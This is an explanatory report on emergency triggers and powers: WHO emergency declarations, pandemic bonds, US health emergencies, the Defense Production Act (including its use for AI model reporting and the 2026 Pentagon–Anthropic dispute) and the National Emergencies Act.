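The exit rule is partly automatic. Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so the committee usually meets at least that often. The emergency itself has no fixed end date, and the Director-General decides when to end it after hearing the committee. The polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force more than ten years later.

### How committees have applied the criteria

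Committees publish a statement after each meeting, and two studies have used these statements to examine how the committees apply the law. Mullen and colleagues (2020) read 66 statements on nine outbreaks, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first months of COVID-19. They recorded which of the three criteria each committee cited and how it explained its advice. Committees often did not say which criteria an outbreak had met, and they interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently.

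*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) extended the work to 101 statements, covering ten outbreaks up to November 2023. One researcher read and coded the statements without a fixed list of categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes. This method is good at finding contradictions between statements, but it cannot reveal what committee members said in private.

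The committees' decisions were substantially contradictory. In 2009 the committee supported declaring an emergency over influenza even though WHO had not yet recognised sustained spread between people on its own scale. Another committee declined to recommend an emergency for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, partly because its members saw no sustained spread between people. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee knew that the virus was passing between people and still did not recommend an emergency at its first meeting. In 2016 gaps in knowledge about the Zika virus were a reason to declare an emergency, although uncertainty can just as easily be a reason to wait.

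Committees also considered matters outside the three criteria. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, members first argued that formal recommendations would not improve the response, and later that a declaration would attract more attention to it. These are sensible considerations, but in weighing them members were judging whether declaring an emergency would be useful instead of whether one existed. The law in *Field v. Clark* required a president who found a foreign tariff unreasonable to act on that finding, whereas WHO's committees have treated the finding of an emergency as optional.

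Later statements explained more, and their average length rose from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards. The committee on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was the first to discuss all three criteria in detail. Its members were nevertheless divided at their second meeting, in July 2022, when nine opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Tedros declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee in this way.

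### Three slow declarations and a fast one

The time between the first official report of an outbreak and the declaration of an emergency has varied from days to almost a year.

| Outbreak | First official report | Emergency declared | Interval | Deaths reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | 932 |
| Ebola, Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | About 1,700 |
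| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | About 170 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | 80 suspected |

In West Africa, the delay came before the emergency committee met. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone all had Ebola cases by the end of May 2014, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, said in June that the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected governments and damaging their economies. The committee first met on 6 August, and the Director-General declared an emergency on its advice two days later.

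The committee for the Congo outbreak met much sooner, but it declined three times to recommend an emergency, in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. By the June meeting, Ebola had killed people in neighbouring Uganda. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that it had spread internationally. Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* reported that the committee also described the response as short of money and staff. The committee recommended an emergency in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a city of about two million people on the border with Rwanda. By then, the third criterion, a potential need for international coordination, had been hard to deny for months.

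The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed fewer than 600 cases, and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. In its statement, it complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice, since WHO had no intermediate level of alarm. Tedros then travelled to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping. When the committee met again on 30 January, there were about 7,700 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. It recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day.

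### Whether earlier declarations would have saved lives

When an epidemic doubles every few days, even a short delay in responding can lead to many more deaths. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled the spread of COVID-19 in the United States and estimated that about 32,000 fewer people would have died by 3 May if Americans had adopted the same control measures one week earlier. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January 2020.

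But the model measured the effect of earlier control measures, which a declaration does not impose. The panel called February 2020 a "lost month" because so many countries responded to WHO's highest alarm by waiting to see what would happen. WHO lost about eight days by waiting until 30 January to declare an emergency, while most governments outside East Asia took about six more weeks to adopt strong measures. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the declaration.

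Governments reacted more visibly when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, although the term had no legal force and the regulations did not then define it. At least 16 countries announced lockdowns within about a week. Clift thought that the announcement must have had some effect, but he recognised that the virus was by then obviously spreading and that Italy had already locked down nationwide. The same governments might have acted that week even if Tedros had said nothing.

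The case that delay was harmful is stronger for West Africa, where the response depended on foreign money and staff. Kucharski and colleagues (2015) estimated that opening treatment beds a month earlier in Sierra Leone would have prevented another 12,500 infections. But the United States did not announce its large military deployment until mid-September, more than five weeks after the declaration. An earlier declaration would have saved lives only if donors had also acted sooner. Donors did act quickly in the Congo, where the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response a week after the July 2019 declaration.

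The record suggests that a late declaration matters most to countries that need outside help. Wealthy governments can read the same outbreak reports as WHO and act without waiting for a declaration, so their failure in February 2020 had more to do with their own decisions than with the eight-day delay.

### Influenza in 2009 and the dormant vaccine contracts

WHO received the opposite complaint after 2009. Besides the emergency declaration, it used a six-step scale for influenza pandemics. The top step, phase 6, required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, regardless of how ill the virus made people.

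Several European governments had tied vaccine purchases to this scale. A vaccine against a new influenza strain takes months to produce, and factories cannot supply everyone at once, so the governments signed contracts in advance to reserve doses. The contracts took effect only once WHO declared a pandemic, which it did by announcing phase 6 on 11 June 2009, seven weeks after the emergency declaration.

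The disease was much milder for most people than planners had feared. Germany ordered 50 million doses, later negotiated the order down to 34 million, and vaccinated only about 8 percent of its population. Britain could cancel part of its order with one manufacturer, Baxter, because that contract had a break clause. Its contract with GlaxoSmithKline had none, so officials had to negotiate a way out.

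In June 2010, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Critics pointed out that some of WHO's advisers had links to drug companies and that WHO had kept the names of the committee's members secret. In 2011, a review committee under Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but it criticised the secrecy and the lack of a consistent measure of severity.

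This was a false trigger for the vaccine contracts, although WHO had applied its scale correctly. The new virus had caused a pandemic, which may have killed 280,000 people by the estimate Clift cites. But buyers wanted protection against a severe pandemic, and the trigger in their contracts measured only the spread of the virus. They could have added a condition about severity, but in June 2009 nobody knew how severe the disease would be, and waiting for reliable figures would have delayed production by months. A right to reduce the order later would have addressed the problem without that delay.

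A false alarm may also delay the next declaration. Clift suggests that criticism of WHO's haste in 2009 could have contributed to its delay over Ebola in 2014. This is plausible, but the emails from June 2014 show that officials also had more immediate political worries.

### The "pandemic emergency" and Ebola in 2026

Since 19 September 2025 the regulations have had a second, higher level of alarm. Governments added it because they and WHO had reacted slowly to COVID-19, Think Global Health explains. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* defines a pandemic emergency as an international emergency that a communicable disease causes and that meets four further conditions:

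- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

The phrase "at high risk" lets the Director-General act before lagging signals such as full hospitals appear. It also requires him to make another difficult judgement, because none of the conditions has a numerical threshold. The resolution in WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* asked WHO to develop an approach to risk assessment for both levels of alarm.

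The higher level is still mostly a stronger warning. A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, would link it to supplies of vaccines and medicines. According to WHO, governments were still negotiating an annex to the treaty in February 2026, and countries could not sign until governments adopted it. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, reported that the United States and a few other countries rejected the amended regulations and are not bound by them.

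The first test came within eight months, on 15 May 2026, when laboratories confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, in the Congolese province of Ituri. Tedros consulted the governments of Congo and Uganda and declared an international emergency on 17 May.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applied each of the three criteria. The outbreak was extraordinary because there was no approved vaccine or treatment, health workers had died, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many cases remained undetected. It had spread internationally because two infected travellers with no apparent link to each other had reached Kampala, the Ugandan capital. International cooperation was needed to find out how large the outbreak was, coordinate surveillance and the response, and expand operations on the ground.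 Tedros treated uncertainty about its size as a reason to act at once.

The statement also said that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, but it did not discuss the four conditions or explain the reasoning. That conclusion fits WHO's assessment that the risk was high in the region and low worldwide. The committee met two days later, on 19 May, and agreed with both decisions.

WHO did not declare an emergency over another outbreak that month, a cluster of hantavirus infections on the cruise ship *MV Hondius*. It had caused 11 cases and three deaths by 13 May, and the virus had probably passed between people on board. The early death rate was 27 percent, close to the 33 percent among suspected Ebola cases. In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) attribute the different decisions mainly to how easily each virus spreads,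 but they also mention politics and the memory of West Africa. In this instance, judgement worked better than a numerical threshold based on the death rate, which would have treated the two outbreaks alike.

The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November, half as many deaths as in the whole West African epidemic. But Uganda stopped transmission quickly. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported in August that it had found no new cases there since 16 July. Kenya and Nigeria also had cases, but neither was reporting new ones by November.

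WHO acted two days after laboratory confirmation, but the virus had probably circulated unnoticed for weeks before that. A faster decision cannot make up for late detection. Armed conflict and the lack of a vaccine then made the epidemic hard to control despite the emergency declaration. On 18 November Tedros kept the emergency in force, and later that month WHO (2026) called for better security and faster research.

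### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank tried to pay for outbreak responses without waiting for anyone's judgement. It sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest, which donor governments helped to pay. If an outbreak met set numerical conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the World Bank would give it to poor countries fighting the disease.

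A severe enough Ebola outbreak could release $150 million. The first payment required at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. These conditions suited an epidemic like the one in West Africa, where three small countries with busy borders each had thousands of cases.

The Congo outbreak of 2018–2020 killed more than 2,200 people, about nine times the first threshold. The bonds paid nothing because nearly all the deaths were in Congo, which is about as large as Western Europe, and only a few were in Uganda. Uganda's precautions helped keep deaths there below 20, so containing the disease also prevented a payment. The facility had a second, smaller fund that officials could use at their discretion, and it provided about $60 million for the outbreak.

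The conditions for a coronavirus were stricter about time. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, there had to be at least 250 deaths with 20 or more in a second country, and cases had to be growing fast enough in the world's poorest countries. COVID-19 met the conditions on deaths easily, and the 12 weeks ended in late March 2020. In early April the firm that made the calculations found that growth in the poorest countries was still too slow. On 17 April, 78 days after WHO declared an emergency, it found that the growth condition had been met. By then about 150,000 people had died worldwide.

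The bonds then paid out $195.84 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had argued in 2019 that the thresholds were too high and too late to help stop an outbreak, which is cheapest to control when it is small. Many poor countries also had few tests in early 2020, so a condition based on confirmed cases partly measured their testing capacity.

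Investors had reason to want such conditions, because they needed to estimate their chance of losing money and to know that no official could take it by making an announcement that favoured the recipients. Earlier or looser conditions would have made losses more likely and raised the interest rate. Numerical triggers that transfer money between parties generally have this difficulty, because each side wants protection from the other's judgement. The World Bank did not go ahead with a second issue of pandemic bonds.

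### American declarations and the delay in testing

The United States has several emergency powers for public health, and each depends on its own declaration. Officials activated three of the main ones in early 2020.

| Date | Declaration | Decider | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Public health emergency | Secretary of Health and Human Services | More flexible use of federal health funds and staff |
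| 4 February | Need for emergency tests | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Regulators can authorise tests without full approval |
| 13 March | National emergency | President | Together with the first declaration, allows the Secretary to waive hospital rules |

The law lets the Secretary declare a public health emergency whenever he finds, after consulting health officials, that one exists. It sets no threshold for that finding. A declaration lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and renewals kept the COVID-19 declaration in force until May 2023. Waivers of federal rules for hospitals, such as limits on where they could treat patients, also required a declaration by the President, which came six weeks after the Secretary's, on 13 March 2020. Orders for ventilators and masks came under another law, the Defense Production Act.

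The second declaration was supposed to make tests available quickly, since full approval can take months or longer. Under an emergency use authorisation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept a test that may be effective if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and there is no adequate approved alternative. On 4 February, the day of the declaration, the FDA authorised a test that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had developed.

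The declaration had the opposite effect on hospital and university laboratories. The FDA did not normally require them to seek its approval for tests they designed and used themselves, but during a declared emergency it expected them to obtain an authorisation first. A laboratory that could have offered its own test in January now had to submit data and wait for authorisation.

This would have mattered less if the CDC's test had worked. Within days, state laboratories began reporting that one of its components gave unreliable results, and most could not use the test. Alexander Greninger, who was developing a test at the University of Washington, emailed the FDA his application in February and learned that he also had to mail a copy on a disc. By late February the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, not counting Americans the government had brought home from abroad, while South Korea had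 tested more than 50,000.

On 24 February the association of public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA changed its policy to let qualified laboratories start testing once they had checked that their tests worked. They then had 15 business days to apply for authorisation. Testing expanded rapidly in March, although shortages of swabs and chemicals continued to limit it.

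The authorisation rule, the faulty CDC test and narrow guidelines on whom to test all contributed to the delay. The rule's contribution was avoidable, because the FDA had used emergency authorisations in earlier outbreaks and could have announced the February exception on the day of the declaration. Nobody seems to have checked in advance how activating the power would affect laboratories that were already free to act.

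The FDA's experience with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, showed that the review requirement did serve a purpose. In March the FDA let companies sell these tests without authorisation if they did their own checks and notified the agency. More than a hundred products reached the market, and many were inaccurate. On 4 May the FDA reversed this policy and gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation.

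## Wartime production powers: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, and American officials used it in 2020 to buy ventilators and masks. Unlike a WHO declaration, an order under the Act binds the companies that receive it. But the law sets almost no conditions for using these powers, so their effect has depended on whether a President wanted to use them and which staff, contracts and factories were ready.

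### The powers in force

The Act now has three parts, Titles I, III and VII, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes in detail. These titles contain four powers relevant here.

| Power | What the government can do | Finding required |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Make a company accept an order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders | That this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" |
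| Allocation (Title I) | Decide who receives a material and how much | The same. To control general distribution to civilians, also that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship |
| Financial support (Title III) | Lend, guarantee loans, pay subsidies, buy goods or promise to buy them | Generally, that the support is essential to defence and that industry would not provide enough without it |
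| Information (Title VII) | Demand records and answers from companies | That the information is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act |

A priority order requires a company to fill the government's order before others. Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a week and has promised the next 500 to hospitals. If the Navy places a priority order for 200 pumps, due in two weeks, the factory must make those first, and the hospitals receive their last pumps two weeks late. The order does not increase the factory's weekly output. The factory also passes the priority on to its suppliers, who must fill its order for motors ahead of other orders.

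The company charges its normal price, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays. The company can refuse an order on a few grounds, for instance if it does not supply the item or the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale. Wilfully disobeying a priority order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The maximum fine for withholding information is also $10,000, which is very little for a large company.

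Only financial support adds capacity directly, and it takes much longer. The government has to choose a project and sign a contract, and then the company has to buy and install machines and hire people to run them.

### Lapsed powers and short renewals

The original Act also included powers to requisition equipment and supplies and to control wages and prices, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history for the US Army. Other parts dealt with labour disputes and consumer credit. Congress let these powers lapse in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, and kept the rest.

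Most of the Act's remaining provisions expire unless Congress renews them, though a few are permanent. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. One lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, covering the entire Gulf War, when the Pentagon had to rely on other laws to give military orders priority. Another came in October and November 2025.

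Three short extensions followed, to 30 January, 30 September and 11 December 2026. The latest is part of a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed in early September. According to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that law, the Act is extended for the length of the stopgap. Congress may therefore extend both again in December, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another temporary extension among the likely outcomes.

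### A finding in place of a trigger

The Act specifies no signal or threshold. The President decides what national defence needs, and no agency has to investigate first, whereas the Tariff Commission had to investigate before Coolidge could raise the duty on barium dioxide. Congress has widened the definition of national defence, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. The definition now also covers energy production, homeland security and space.

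The President can waive some of the required findings and other conditions for subsidies and purchases, including the need for Congress to approve support above $50 million. He can do so during a national emergency, or by determining that action is necessary to avert a shortage that would severely harm national defence. President Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) records that a later determination on oil production and refining also waived the conditions.

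Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the government has used such findings to support energy projects. Congress had set aside $1 billion for the Act in 2025. Using an April finding that natural gas capacity was critical to defence, the Energy Department put $42 million towards a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. It also planned to spend up to $425 million on upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million on a coal export terminal in California. Officials justified the projects partly on the grounds that they could lower energy bills. Republican candidates in close races appeared at several of the announcements shortly before the midterm elections.

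These projects may help the armed forces, since bases use electricity and fuel. But a condition that a gas pipeline, solar panels and missile parts can all meet does little to limit the power. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises administrations of both parties for using the Act to subsidise favoured industries.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would add something closer to a trigger by letting the President use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also abolish the waivers and limit each subsidy to a year, with renewals of up to 180 days. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The emergency requirement might restrict a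 President less than it seems to, because he declares national emergencies himself and dozens are in force at any time.

### Korea and the steel seizure

President Truman had the power to control prices from September 1950, but he did not impose a general freeze until 26 January 1951. He first tried voluntary restraint while prices rose quickly. The new price-control agency also had too few staff to enforce controls, which its first head gave as one reason for waiting.

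Production controls also took time. In July 1951, a year after the war began, officials started allocating steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian factories under a single plan. Loans and purchase guarantees under the Act helped roughly double American aluminium production by the mid-1950s and establish a titanium industry. The Act was only partly responsible, because generous tax write-offs under a separate law also encouraged companies to build plants. Most of this capacity arrived too late for the first year of fighting.

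A 1952 steel dispute showed the limits of presidential power. In April, steelworkers were about to strike over pay, and President Truman feared a stoppage would cut off weapons production. On 8 April he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

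Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the President needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but Truman had not met them. The government's lawyers had called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered giving the President power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

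Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence on later law. He reasoned that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He placed the seizure in the last group. A standby law can therefore add to a President's power when followed and reduce it when bypassed. After the decision, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

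### Routine orders in peacetime

The Act's most common use, which attracts little attention, is to place priority orders. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 a year, covering nearly everything it buys for weapons programmes. It reserves a higher grade, which takes precedence over ordinary priority orders, for a few urgent programmes. Suppliers can meet most priority orders without delaying other customers.

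Through this constant use, military suppliers have learned how to recognise a priority order, pass it down the supply chain and ask the Commerce Department to settle conflicts between orders. Medical equipment makers that rarely sell to the armed forces had much less experience of the system when the pandemic began.

### Ventilators and masks in 2020

On 18 March 2020, almost seven weeks after a public health emergency was declared, President Trump found that ventilators and protective equipment met the Act's conditions, and he delegated the priority power to the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS). He said at first that he would use the power only in a worst-case scenario. On 27 March, after publicly accusing General Motors of wasting time, he told the Secretary to require the company to make ventilators. HHS signed the first large contracts under the Act on 8 April.

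| Supplier | Contract | Quantity | Delivery promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, with Ventec | 8 April | 30,000 ventilators | End of August | Completed by about 1 September |
| Philips | 8 April | 43,000 ventilators | End of December | HHS cancelled the rest after about 12,300 |
| General Electric, with Ford | 16 April | 50,000 ventilators | 13 July | Completed by about 1 September |

By mid-April HHS had ordered about 187,000 ventilators for delivery during 2020. It expected only about 6,200 by 8 May and 29,500 by 1 June, but the first wave of hospital patients peaked in April. Hospitals therefore got through that wave mainly with ventilators they already had, borrowed or received from the national stockpile, which held about 16,600 working ventilators in March. Federal officials sent about 4,400 ventilators to New York. By late summer the stockpile had more than 100,000, and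 doctors were putting fewer patients on them, so HHS cancelled most of the Philips order.

It is hard to say how much the legal power sped up production. GM and Ventec, a small ventilator maker, had announced their partnership a week before Trump's order and were already preparing a factory in Indiana. The federal contract guaranteed them a buyer, and its priority rating helped them obtain parts that other manufacturers also wanted. Both would have helped much less without Ventec's finished design and GM's idle workforce.

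The Philips order followed years of failed preparation. Starting in 2010, HHS paid a small company to design a cheap ventilator for the stockpile, but a larger company bought the firm and the project ended with no ventilators delivered. HHS then paid Philips to develop one, and in September 2019 it ordered 10,000 at about $3,280 each, for delivery by 2022. None had arrived when the pandemic began. The emergency contract of April 2020 was for a different model at about $15,000 each. The standing contract had no clause that would speed up delivery in an emergency.

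Masks ran short for similar reasons. The government released about 85 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter fine particles) from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. The stockpile held about 12 million in early March 2020, while HHS estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

On 2 April Trump authorised federal officials to use the Act to obtain respirators from 3M, the largest American manufacturer. Four days later the company agreed to import 166.5 million over three months, mostly from its factories in China. These imports needed China's cooperation, which no American law could compel. The administration had also asked 3M to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. The company objected that this would harm health workers there and invite retaliation, and the agreement let the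 exports continue.

On 11 April the Pentagon announced $133 million to expand domestic respirator production. The three manufacturers it funded would produce 39 million more respirators over the next 90 days, about 1 percent of the yearly need HHS had estimated. The added capacity was more useful in the winter wave than in the spring one.

GAO reported in September 2020 that some protective equipment and testing supplies were still short. It recommended that HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, clarify who was responsible for supplies and explain how they would address the remaining shortages. Both disagreed, saying they had already done much of this work. In November GAO called for agencies to be more open about how they were using the Act and to plan further for securing medical supplies. A year later it found that agencies were taking steps to use the Act better.

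When manufacturing capacity is fixed, giving government orders priority delays other products. In December 2020, the maker of Tepezza, a drug for a serious eye disease, announced a shortage because its contract manufacturer had to put Covid-19 vaccines first. Patients waited several months for the drug. Prioritizing vaccines may well have been right, given the number of lives at stake.

### Reports on large AI models, 2023 to 2025

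President Biden applied the information power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

Until the department set its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 29 days.

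The department began requesting information within about three months. It could move quickly because it had used the same power for decades to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors, and because companies already had most of the answers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it.

Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that the administration was using it to regulate a new technology without a vote. Supporters replied that the government cannot judge what defence requires without knowing what industry is building, and that the order required only information. No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A new President can end a reporting duty created by executive order regardless of what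 AI companies are doing at the time. Some of the first publicly released models that outside researchers estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP appeared the month after the revocation.

### The threat against Anthropic, 2026

The Pentagon considered using the Defense Production Act more forcefully in February 2026. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let the armed forces use its models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the evening of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. According to press accounts, he threatened to invoke the Act or label the company a risk to the military supply chain if it refused.

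The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei confirmed both threats in a public statement on 26 February and refused the demand. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that the law did not yet address. He also called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

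The Pentagon did not carry out the threat to use the Act. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the supply-chain label. The company then challenged the label in court.

This left the main legal question open. A priority order can put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for a product that a company already sells. The government could argue that Claude is already on sale and that Anthropic's restrictions are merely contract terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are among its usual terms of sale, or that a model retrained to ignore them would be a product it does not supply. Anthropic's argument would be considerably stronger if the Pentagon demanded retraining than if it only wanted a clause removed. Whichever side is right, the threat shows how broad the Act's condition is, because a President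 could use the same finding to make an AI company report on its safeguards or loosen them.

### What has to be ready

The Act yields little in the first weeks of a crisis unless trained staff and other resources are already in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage the Act during the pandemic, which may have confused other agencies. A 2009 law required the President to appoint an executive director for the committee that coordinates the Act's use across government. No President did, and Congress removed the requirement in 2014. H.R. 7688 would give the post to the White House budget director and require exercises to determine what resources the government would need to use the powers.

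Spare capacity matters even more. After the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, 3M installed extra mask-making equipment and left it idle. The company started using it in January 2020 and had doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million respirators a month by March, before Trump issued any order to the company. But idle machines cost money every year, and few companies will pay for them unless a government shares the expense.

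Agreements between companies also take time to arrange. In a memorandum of 11 June 2026, Trump found that conditions existed which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The finding allowed weapons manufacturers to work together on shortages in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an April analysis estimating that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four important munitions against Iran. The finding needed only a signature, but Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge, had been working on the arrangement since about September 2025, and the companies still had to agree on what to do and then make the missiles.

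## Emergency powers that outlast or outgrow their purpose

H.R. 7688 relies on the law of national emergencies to limit the President. But that law does a poor job of ending powers once the danger has passed, and it has often taken a lawsuit to stop officials from using them for something Congress never intended.

### The National Emergencies Act

On 5 February 1917, President Wilson issued the first proclamation of national emergency that activated standby powers, and Congress ended it in March 1921. Later emergencies lasted much longer. Four declarations were in force in 1973, and the oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021), a Senate committee that year identified about 470 legal provisions giving the executive extraordinary emergency powers, most of them dormant until a President declared an emergency.

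Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A President must now formally declare an emergency and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, he notifies Congress that it will continue. But the Act does not define an emergency, and nobody else has to agree that one exists.

The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, counts 137 statutory powers that may become available when a President declares an emergency, and another 13 that require a declaration by Congress. It considers many of them measured and sensible, but others could let a President take over domestic communications or seize Americans' bank accounts. The powers a President uses need not relate to the emergency he declares. In an article reposted by Hot Air (2018), a Brennan Center employee gave the example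 of an emergency declared over a nationwide crop blight, which would let the government requisition privately owned ships.

### Why emergencies rarely end

About 50 national emergencies were in force in 2026. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency, citing poor relations with Iran and unfinished work under the agreements that had freed the hostages.

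The annual deadline has little effect because the President both uses the powers and decides whether to keep them. To keep them, he only has to publish a short notice and send it to Congress. Bank regulators have much less freedom to put off closing a failing bank.

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the President's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the President, who can veto it. Congress amended the Act to match in 1985. Ending an emergency against a President's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so 34 senators can block it.

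In 2019, after Congress refused to pay for most of a wall on the Mexican border, President Trump declared an emergency and used a law that releases military construction funds. Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because Biden signed the resolution, and he had already planned to let that emergency expire a month later.

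### Ackerman's escalating majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a different way to end emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He was writing about terrorism, particularly about governments that detain suspects without the usual evidence after an attack. Under his scheme, the executive could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then lapse unless legislators voted to extend it, and each extension would need a larger majority.

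| Extension | Majority needed | Senators, if all 100 vote | Representatives, if all 435 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months or so | More than half | 51 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 70 | 305 |
| Every later two months | 80 percent | 80 | 348 |

A frightened legislature will usually give the government a simple majority, so a single vote is a weak safeguard. Under Ackerman's rule, the government would need support from more and more of its opponents over time to keep its emergency powers. After about six months, 21 senators could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

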